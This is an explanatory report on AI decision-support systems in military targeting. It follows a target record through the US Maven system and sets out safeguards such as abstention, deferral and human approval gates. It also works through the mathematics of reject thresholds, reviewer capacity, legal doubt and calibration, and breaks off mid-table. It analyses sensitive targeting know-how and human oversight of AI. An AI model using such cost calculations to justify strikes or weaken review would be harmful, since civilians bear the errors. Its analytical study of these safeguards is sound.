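# Safety mechanisms for AI that informs military and national-security decisions in democratic states

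## How AI informs defence decisions, and where safeguards can be placed

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to inform decisions that a person then makes. Software used this way is called a decision-support system. It gives a person analyses, rankings or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, lists possible uses such as informing decisions about whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long. Militaries have had such tools since the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that specialists built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The change matters for safety because a hand-written rule always gives the same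 output for the same input, while a learned system can fail in ways its testers never anticipated.

The US military's Maven Smart System is the running example here. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to find objects in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Google helped, then withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Today Maven puts feeds from many sensors and databases on one map, marks possible targets, and lets a user choose a weapon and order a strike from the same screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS based on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official told a conference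 in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, and that another credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran, or about 340 a day.

AI also informs defence decisions other than targeting. In missile warning, software detects launches in sensor data. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven has spotted Iranian missiles heading for Israel. In cyber defence, software flags unusual network activity and ranks the alerts for an analyst. In intelligence analysis, it sorts satellite images, radar tracks and social-media posts and combines them into one picture. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation platform doing this.

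### One target record, from sensor to damage report

Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse with trucks outside, and analysts suspect that an enemy stores rockets there. US doctrine sets most of what happens to the image next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the process into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike. A newer edition exists, but the U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026) still organises units' work around the same phases.

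The first step is collecting data. Drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts produce far more than people can review. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At this step, Maven mostly brings data from different sources together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, so the photograph of the warehouse can appear alongside any intercepts and older database entries that refer to the same place.

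Computer-vision models then do most of the detection and classification. A model draws a yellow box around each object it finds on the user's screen and labels it with its probable type, such as a military truck. Analysts confirm or reject the label. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in one test on old drone video, Maven found a shepherd in under a second, while an analyst had needed 40 seconds. But long after Maven was first used in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre. Identifying the trucks at the warehouse is also easier than judging what the building is used for, and a picture of the roof may not be enough to decide that.

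An analyst who thinks the warehouse matters nominates it as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal material. Maven checks open and classified sources against each other to propose candidates, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Accounts differ on how far language models take part, and public evidence does not settle which is right. Defense One describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with US operations who say that tools like Claude have flagged possible targets for commanders.

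Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies comment on whether the target is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or dual use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Their comments clarify the risk and uncertainty but cannot stop a commander from striking. In validation, a board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it.

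Staff rank the nominated targets by priority and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. Someone also has to match the warehouse with a weapon, and Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the options. In public demonstrations, users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, none of which bears on whether the building holds rockets.

A military lawyer advises the commander on the strike, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage. They work with a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Software now does part of this review too. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around the proposed target in whatever data the customer has chosen, always including the global no-strike list, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains. The customer sets the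 radius and the number of checks. Since the no-strike list can be out of date, a clean result means only that those data show no protected site inside that circle, which is a weaker statement than it looks. (Old data also figure in the preliminary findings on a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, Defense One reports.)

Then the commander approves or refuses. US policy requires a person to select every target, but approving one can take very little action. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a setup in which an operator approves a target and the software then connects sensor to weapon. In one example Palantir gave, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. After the strike, drones and satellites show the damage, and the damage assessment feeds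 into the next round of guidance. The assessment measures whether the weapon had the intended effect, so it can record a success even when the building hit should never have been on the target list.

This process can take weeks or minutes. David Deptula, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait over 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. At the other extreme, doctrine provides for "dynamic targeting", usually within the current 24 hours. The same standards apply, but staff may know the target in less detail. Maven also reduces the number of people who handle the record. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS cites. Saving that labour is much of the system's appeal, but it also leaves fewer people who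 might notice that the warehouse's use has changed.

### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Wood and colleagues suggest asking whether a system advises, recommends or executes, which sorts most cases fairly well. Maven advises when it labels an image and recommends when it ranks strike options. According to *Point, click, destroy*, forces could send the American loitering munition Goalkeeper to find and attack a target on its own, so it would execute. In the arrangement Rozouvan describes, removing one click would turn a recommending system into an executing one.

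An AI system that only makes recommendations can still influence who is killed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts ask for targets and receive a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. An officer, a lawyer and a commander weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. They make the entire decision, but the software has determined how the targets were ranked, which options appeared and what numbers were shown beside them, and they cannot consider options they were never shown.

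Staff officers have always done this to commanders, and the ICRC accepts that commanders must assess the information available to them and that software may help. AI changes how far anyone can question the list. A staff officer can explain why a building is on it, but the ICRC warns that users of complex machine-learning systems may be willing to engage with the output and unable to do so. When one tool merges several steps that people used to take separately, the human role can shrink to a "rubber stamp", a yes or no on a finished plan.

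The law sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the decision chain, Lyngaas reports, but it holds commanders responsible for the result. The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to make the legal judgements themselves, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision-support systems.

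### Where safeguards can act

Engineers and commanders can put a safeguard at almost any step of the chain. The kinds of safeguard differ in where they act and what they would stop.

| Safeguard | How it works, and where | Failure it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on input data | People or software compare a record with other, fresher sources, at collection and again at review | A stale, false or planted record travels down the chain |
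| Abstention | At detection, classification or ranking, the system refuses to answer when its chance of error is too high | A guess passes for a finding |
| Deferral | The system abstains and passes the case to a named alternative, such as a human analyst or another sensor | A hard case drops out of sight because nobody picks it up |
| Human approval gate ("human in the loop") | At nomination, approval or strike, nothing happens until a person approves | A wrong recommendation turns into action with nobody having judged it |
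| Supervision with a veto ("human on the loop") | The system acts unless a person stops it, usually where events move too fast for case-by-case approval | A malfunction keeps running |
| Limits on permitted actions | Fixed bounds on place, time, type of target or weapon hold whatever the recommendation | An action goes beyond what the commander or the law allows |
| Logging for later audit | Every step leaves a record of inputs, outputs and approvals | Nobody can trace an error, so it happens again |

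Of the two arrangements that involve a person, an approval gate stops the action if that person does nothing, while supervision with a veto lets it go ahead. A distracted operator therefore only delays the action at an approval gate, but could allow a death under supervision with a veto.

Some of these safeguards already exist in doctrine under other names. The restricted target list limits permitted actions, and forces may not exceed a restriction until the headquarters that set it agrees. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes similar limits on the software, with commanders deciding when, where and in what setting their units may use a decision-support system. It also wants units to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps.

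People can override most safeguards by proceeding despite a warning, a block or a contrary recommendation. Overrides are sometimes right, since warnings can be wrong. But the people who approve, veto and override also make errors. Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which can lead an officer to approve a bad target. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting the advice too often, and it can lead the same officer to dismiss a good warning about that target.

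### What more data can and cannot settle

Abstention and deferral need some estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. Part of that uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. For example, according to *Point, click, destroy*, early Maven models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused similar problems. More images can fix this, but they are expensive (one algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images) and sometimes the data do not exist. CSET notes that combat data are scarce and that an enemy's deception can skew them.

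Other uncertainty remains no matter how much data anyone collects. CSET's example is the question "What will the enemy do?" More imagery of the warehouse could show whether trucks come and go at night, but not whether the enemy commander, who may not have decided yet, will move the rockets tomorrow. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not perfectly sharp, because an intercepted order can reveal some of what the enemy intends, but it still affects the choice of safeguard. Deferral to another sensor may well find missing information, but when the enemy has yet to choose, deferral provides only a second opinion, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

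Three measures describe how well a system handles uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The ICRC imagines a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank. If the system is well calibrated, 15 of every 100 vehicles given that score are something else. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A classifier that receives 1,000 records, abstains on 200 and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%.

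### Who can demand an account

Any army with this software would face these problems, but in a democracy the people who make the decisions also answer to the law, a legislature, courts and the public. Lyngaas reports that after the Minab strike, some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". An answer like that is worth little unless someone can check it, which requires logs that outsiders with the right clearance can read.

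The account can also come late. The Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, reports to Congress on civilian casualties every year. Its latest report (Department of War, 2026) updated what it had told Congress about operations in 2018 and 2023.

Requirements to protect civilians are not always matched by staff and money. New targeting doctrine from May 2026 adds requirements on civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). But the Department of War (2026) acknowledged in the annual report of its center for civilian protection that staff and money for that work were still at reduced levels at the end of fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration had sought to shut the center, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, but Congress had written it into law and would have to vote to remove it.

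## When a system should decline to answer: the mathematics of abstention and deferral

A system that abstains or defers needs a confidence threshold below which it does not answer. The standard way to set one comes from work on machines that read printed characters, some of which were ambiguous because of worn print and electrical noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a weight to each possible outcome and chose the decisions with the lowest expected loss. The same method works for labels on satellite images, although people will argue much more about the weights.

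### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs E, an abstention costs A and a right answer costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it abstains, the cost is A whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

(1 − p) × E ≤ A.

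Dividing by E and rearranging gives Chow's rule: answer only if p ≥ 1 − A/E.

If a wrong vehicle label does ten times as much damage as a call to an analyst, A/E is 0.1, and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining does a fifth as much damage as an error, so the threshold is 80%. The system then has to determine only whether its probability of being right is at least 80%, not the exact figure, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

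The confidence a system needs before it should answer depends only on the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system has no reason to abstain if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error. A headquarters that treats every delay as nearly as bad as a mistake therefore rules out abstention on such questions, perhaps without noticing.

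All of this assumes that p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Obtaining the probabilities is a separate problem. AI agents that act over many steps pose another, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run.

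### Trading coverage for accuracy

Raising the confidence threshold for answering makes the system answer fewer cases, which lowers its coverage. If the system tends to be more confident on the cases it gets right, it also gets a smaller share of the answered cases wrong, which lowers its selective risk. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off.

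Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including aeroplanes, ships and trucks. Their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it had to answer every case. They then let the user choose a maximum error rate. Their procedure sorts about 5,000 labelled images by the network's confidence and searches for a limit that keeps a statistical bound on the error rate under that maximum while rejecting as few images as possible. On about 5,000 other images, the limits it found gave these results:

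| Maximum error rate the user chose | Share of images answered (coverage) | Errors among the answers (selective risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The first abstentions are the most useful. Out of 10,000 images, the network would get about 650 wrong if it answered them all. With the maximum error rate on answered images set at 5%, it abstains on about 400 and avoids about 180 errors, or nearly one for every two abstentions. Lowering the maximum from 2% to 1% adds another 610 abstentions and prevents about 54 more errors, or one for every eleven abstentions. The other ten images in each eleven go to a person even though the network would have classified them correctly.

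Chow found the general relation behind this pattern in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If you plot errors against rejections, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the chance of error at which the system starts rejecting, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. If the system rejects cases below 90% confidence, a case right at that limit has a 10% chance of being wrong, so rejecting ten like it prevents one error on average.

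Some armed forces will not want to specify how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and would rather fix a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to accept cases below some level of expected error and reject those above it, if necessary tossing a weighted coin for cases exactly at that level. Choosing a maximum error rate therefore implies a judgement about how bad errors are compared with abstentions. If the resulting threshold is 95% confidence, whoever chose the rate is treating one error as being as bad as 20 abstentions.

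Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but only for new images from the same source as the labelled ones. A limit tuned on footage from Afghanistan would have given the early Maven models no guarantee in the Philippines. Abstaining also leaves more errors on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, the network still got about 10% of its answers wrong after abstaining on 40% of the images.

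### Strike, hold or review

Chow's rule in its simple form treats all errors as equally bad, but in targeting some errors are worse than others. For the warehouse with the trucks, let p now be the probability that it is a military objective. Suppose that wrongly striking a civilian object carries a loss of 100, failing to strike a military one a loss of 5, and a review a loss of 1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real losses. In this example, a review is an analyst's fresh look at the evidence, and the commander approves every strike put forward.

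If p is the probability that striking is correct, striking has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p) and holding fire has an expected loss of 5 × p. Review has a loss of 1 if the reviewer never makes a mistake, because the right decision always follows. Striking without review has the lowest expected loss only if 100 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.99. Holding fire has the lowest only if 5 × p is below 1, which means p is below 0.20. Cases between these two thresholds should go to review.

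This range is lopsided because striking a civilian building is counted as a worse error than sparing a military one. An unreviewed strike requires 99% confidence that the building is military, while dropping the matter requires only 80% confidence that it is civilian. Without a reviewer, there is a single threshold, a probability of about 0.952 that the building is military, at which striking and holding have the same expected loss.

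Real reviewers make mistakes. At p = 0.95, the expected loss without review is 5 from striking and 4.75 from holding. Suppose a reviewer recognises every military object but mistakes 10% of civilian objects for military ones. The review itself still adds a loss of 1. The building has a 5% chance of being civilian, so the reviewer's errors add 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5. The total is 1.5, so the review is well worth having. If the reviewer instead mistakes 90% of civilian objects for military ones, the errors add 4.5, and the total of 5.5 is worse than either striking or holding without review.

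| Probability that the object is military | Strike | Hold | Perfect review | Reviewer who passes 10% of civilian objects | Reviewer who passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

In the 0.50 row, the fairly good reviewer, who catches nine civilian objects out of ten, does worse than holding fire, which would have protected all ten. For this reviewer, the range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.20–0.99 to about 0.73–0.99. It disappears for the bad reviewer, and for anyone else who passes more than about 79% of civilian objects. If the fairly good reviewer also rejected a fifth of the real military objects, the cost at 0.95 would rise from 1.5 to 2.45.

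The value of a human approval gate therefore depends entirely on what the reviewer adds to the decision. A reviewer who looks at the same old database entry as the software will tend to repeat its mistake, however careful they are, while a reviewer with a fresh photograph may catch it. The gate looks the same on an organisation chart in both cases. Only experiments on people can establish which of the reviewers in the table is closer to a real analyst.

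In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) proved a general version for plain accuracy: sending a set of cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. They tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The reviewer had to beat about 93%, the model's accuracy on the days it would have sent for review. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy reduced the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated mistakes fell at random, but real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones they would receive, so I think their accuracy across all cases would need to be higher than 93%.

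The same study shows that a sensible default can avoid most of the penalty for errors without any human review. Yu and colleagues set the penalty for missing a dangerously warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1. Always choosing the model's likelier answer led to an average penalty of about 2.6 a day. An automatic default that accounted for the unequal penalties reduced this to about 0.6. Chow's rule, with a perfect reviewer checking 31% of days, reduced it to about 0.4. A more elaborate estimate of the model's errors ranked them slightly better than plain confidence did, but led to a higher penalty than Chow's rule.

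### Learning to defer

Ordinary abstention depends only on the system's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that it should also depend on how well whoever takes over the case would decide it. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising a rare type without pigment. Ordinary abstention would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

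Learning to defer, the alternative proposed by Madras and colleagues, trains the system to hand over the cases where the human is more likely to be right. During training, the loss counts the system's error when it answers and the human's error when it defers, so the system learns to defer where the human's errors add less to the loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the method reduces to ordinary abstention if the human is equally reliable on every case.

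When all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the human is at least as likely as the system to be right on this case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is 70% sure about a vehicle under camouflage netting, and analysts get such vehicles right 60% of the time. It is 90% sure about a second vehicle, of a type that analysts get right 97% of the time. Chow's rule with a limit of 80% would defer the first and answer the second, while learning to defer would answer the first and defer the second.

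This method also can't run a targeting process alone, because it only picks the better of two judges. In the case of the first vehicle, 70% may be the better figure but still far too low for a strike. The system would need holding fire as a third option, as in the warehouse example.

To learn when to defer, a system also needs training examples that each contain the case, the true answer and the human's answer. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could stand in for data on one particular person, since human errors tend to follow common patterns. In targeting, the true answer is probably harder to get than the human's. Nobody may ever visit a building that the commander decided not to strike, and a damage report on one that forces did strike may not establish what it was used for. Exercises and old imagery with known answers can supply some of the missing data, if people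 make the same mistakes on them as they do in war.

People's accuracy also changes over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that learned from the early readings would send these radiologists too many cases by noon. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the human's recent decisions were right and adjusts how much it defers. It beat the standard method in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the humans were simulated. In use, such a system can learn only from cases it deferred, and only once someone has checked the human's decision. A hospital might do that check within days, but for a military target it could take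 months, if it happens at all, which is too late to adjust for changes during an analyst's shift.

### When there are too few reviewers

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours of work. That requires 14 people on duty around the clock, or 42 eight-hour shifts a day. At the pace officials reported for Maven in the war against Iran, about 340 targets a day, 20-minute reviews would require five people on duty around the clock.

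The strike, hold or review rule doesn't send everything to review, which helps a little. If the 1,000 probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (another invented assumption), 790 of them fall between 0.20 and 0.99, and 11 perfect reviewers can handle them. With fewer people, some of those cases must go without review. Yu and colleagues proved that the cheapest solution is to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and work down the list. Doing that moves both limits inwards:

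| Reviewers at work around the clock | Reviews a day | Hold below | Strike without review above | Military objects not struck, a day | Civilian objects struck, a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 790 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 360 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 186 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 144 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 332 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 454 | 1.1 |

With five reviewers, each review has to reduce the expected penalty by about 3, instead of 1, to be worthwhile. This lowers the confidence required for an unreviewed strike from 99% to 97%, and about ten times as many civilian objects get hit, even though the penalty for hitting one hasn't changed. Most of the errors caused by the shortage are missed military targets, because the penalties invented for this example treat those as less serious.

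Commanders under pressure may not accept that. Suppose they insist on holding fire only below 0.20, as before, and strike whatever the five reviewers can't check. Even if the reviewers take the 360 objects in the range most likely to be civilian, the force strikes everything above 0.56 unreviewed, including about 97 civilian objects a day. The number of reviewers and their skill are the same as in the second row of the table, and only the default for unreviewed cases differs.

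Alternatively, five people could review all 1,000 targets by spending about seven minutes on each, and every record would then carry an approval. But if hurrying raises the share of civilian objects they miss from 10% to 80%, the reviews are no longer worth doing at any probability.

Scarce reviews can do more good where the software seems confident than where it is least sure. In the example, a perfect review reduces the expected loss by 3.75 at 0.95, where a mistake would be very harmful, but by only 1.5 at 0.50. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same point about checking the output of language models: priority should depend on the chance of error, the likely harm, the resources a review takes and whether a reviewer can do anything about the problem. In its test, ranking cases this way did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, under the benchmark's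 own assumptions about which errors reviewers could fix.

A fixed penalty for deferral is also a simplification. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models reviewers with a queue, where the penalty for deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting. The same record might therefore deserve a review on a quiet night but not during an offensive, when many cases are waiting.

Unfamiliar data can fill the review queue all at once. Yu and colleagues gave their river system a detector that sends a case to review if it looks unlike the training data. When they applied the system to ten new river stations, the detector flagged every day at every station. The flags were reasonable, because the model was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days there. But sending every case to review gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations only because the simulated reviewers were perfect and unlimited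 in number. An army that moves to a new theatre should expect the same surge in its first weeks, when its analysts also know the place least.

### Who sets the costs, and whether lives belong in the sum

All of these results depend on the costs of 100, 5 and 1, and no experiment can supply the real ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to a driver. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, warns that badly chosen costs distort the limit and therefore everything the system does. An engineer at a supplier could easily end up choosing the costs by default, because the software needs some number to run.

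One remedy is to keep the limits out of the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a commercial design in which the model gives only probabilities, the customer sets the limits separately, and the system logs which version of the limits was in force for each decision. The paper doesn't test whether this design improves decisions, but the logged limits can show how a force weighs different errors. With no reviewer, a force that strikes when the probability that a target is military exceeds 0.95 is treating a wrongly struck civilian object as 19 times as bad as a missed military one, since 0.95/0.05 is 19. At 0.99 the ratio is 99, and at 0.80 it is 4. An inspector or a legislator can work out this ratio without seeing the model, then ask who approved it.

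Many people will object to this calculation because it treats a family's house as something that enough missed trucks can outweigh. It also gives every civilian object the same weight, whether it is an empty shed or a full apartment block. Defenders can reply that every limit implies a ratio, so refusing to write the ratio down only hides it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the ratio should be free to move. Suppose a commander decides that one missile launcher matters so much that missing it should have a weight of 500 instead of 5. With no reviewer available, the arithmetic now favours a strike whenever the probability is above 0.17, even when the target is probably civilian. Anyone who finds that unacceptable will want a fixed floor under the strike limit that no amount of military value can lower.

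### Doubt as a legal threshold

The law of war provides something like that floor. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In the example, the default for an unresolved case is therefore to hold. The commander who wanted to strike the launcher at 0.17 can't strike a house on those odds, and neither can the commander who strikes whatever the reviewers didn't reach.

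The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. If any doubt were enough to rule out an attack, soldiers would need to be 100% certain that a target was military, and nobody could attack a house, even one with a rocket launcher in the garden. At 50%, soldiers could attack a school that was slightly more likely than not to be a command post, and the presumption of civilian use would mean very little. The threshold must lie somewhere between, and lawyers are unlikely to agree on a number.

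They have a good reason to resist one. A well-calibrated score of 0.99 is an average over many objects, and it may leave out what an analyst can see in this case, such as children in the yard. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a reviewer is available, that duty could require a review at 0.995, even though the cost calculation would not call for one. Even if the warehouse is certainly military, someone must judge separately whether a strike would do excessive harm to the people next door.

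### When holding fire can kill

In the examples so far, wrongly holding fire has done little harm, but in air defence it may do a great deal. Suppose a radar track is either a missile heading for a crowded ship or an airliner, and p is the probability that it is a missile. Suppose also that shooting down the airliner does 200 units of harm and letting the missile through does 100 (again, invented numbers). If there is no time for review, firing has the lower expected harm when p is above about 0.67. At 0.70, the expected harm is 60 from firing and 70 from holding, so even the better choice is terrible.

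Review helps only if it finishes in time. Using a perfect reviewer incurs a loss of 1, plus the loss of the ship if the missile arrives first. When the probability of a missile is 0.70 and there is a 10% chance that a missile would arrive before the reviewer finishes, review has an expected loss of 8 and is clearly the best choice. If that chance is 90%, the expected loss is 64, which is worse than firing at once, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

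Some people would refuse to fire at a track that has a 30% chance of being an airliner, regardless of the calculation. That position is defensible, and it means accepting a 70% chance of losing the ship. If the system abstains and no one has time to step in, whether it fires depends on the default its designers built in, which someone has to choose before the track appears.

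## How uncertainty is estimated, and when the estimates fail

Chow's rule and similar rules compare a probability with a threshold, so they work only if the probability is roughly right. Image classifiers produce a percentage for every label, and engineers have several ways of making it match how often the label is correct. Nearly all of these methods rely on test images that resemble the ones the system will process in use, but in war the two often differ.

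### How a classifier produces a percentage

A typical image classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a small final layer turns the features into a raw score for each possible label. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into percentages:

probability of a label = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all labels.

Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle scores of 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for tank. Softmax turns these into about 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula doesn't ensure that vehicles rated 84% likely to be trucks are trucks 84% of the time. The percentages also add up to 100 whatever is in the picture, so even a tractor will have its percentages divided among truck, bus and tank.

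The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose so that the percentages fit a set of labelled images the classifier did not train on. With a temperature of 2, the same vehicle is 63% truck, 23% bus and 14% tank. Temperature scaling can reduce the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, but it cannot correct the answer because the order of the labels never changes.

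Ensembles use several networks, each trained from a different random start, and average their answers. If five networks give "truck" 95%, 90%, 85%, 50% and 40%, the average is 72%, while the first one alone would have reported 95%. But networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake.

Bayesian methods consider many plausible settings of the network, weighted by how well each fits the training data. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so engineers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network perhaps ten times, with random parts switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. A Gaussian-process layer replaces the network's final layer with a statistical model that keeps a range of possible functions instead of just one.

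Out-of-distribution detection addresses the tractor problem by measuring whether an image resembles the training data at all, whichever label scores highest. One version averages the features of all the training trucks, does the same for every other label, and measures how far a new image is from the nearest average. If the distance is large, the system can abstain even when softmax gives a label 99%. The detector that flagged every day at the new river stations also used out-of-distribution detection.

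### Comparing stated and actual accuracy

To measure calibration, testers run the system on new labelled images, group the answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. With invented numbers, a test on 1,000 vehicles might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
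| 95% | 500 | 405 | 81% | 14 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 14, or 10.4 points. The average doesn't show that the largest gap is in the group people are least likely to check. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it will get 95 of those 500 vehicles wrong, while whoever set the threshold expected 25.

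A low calibration error isn't enough either. A system that reported 73% confidence for all of these vehicles would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 731 of the 1,000 answers are right, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which vehicles to review. Abstention works only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, and Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot fix a bad ranking. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, which for error detection is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random ranking scores 50% on average.

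### How rarity changes what an alarm means

Calibration also depends on how common the target is. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity, which raises an alarm for 95% of military objects, and 95% specificity, which means no alarm for 95% of civilian ones. This is what happens with 2,000 objects:

| Share that is military | Military objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
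| One in two | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| One in 20 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
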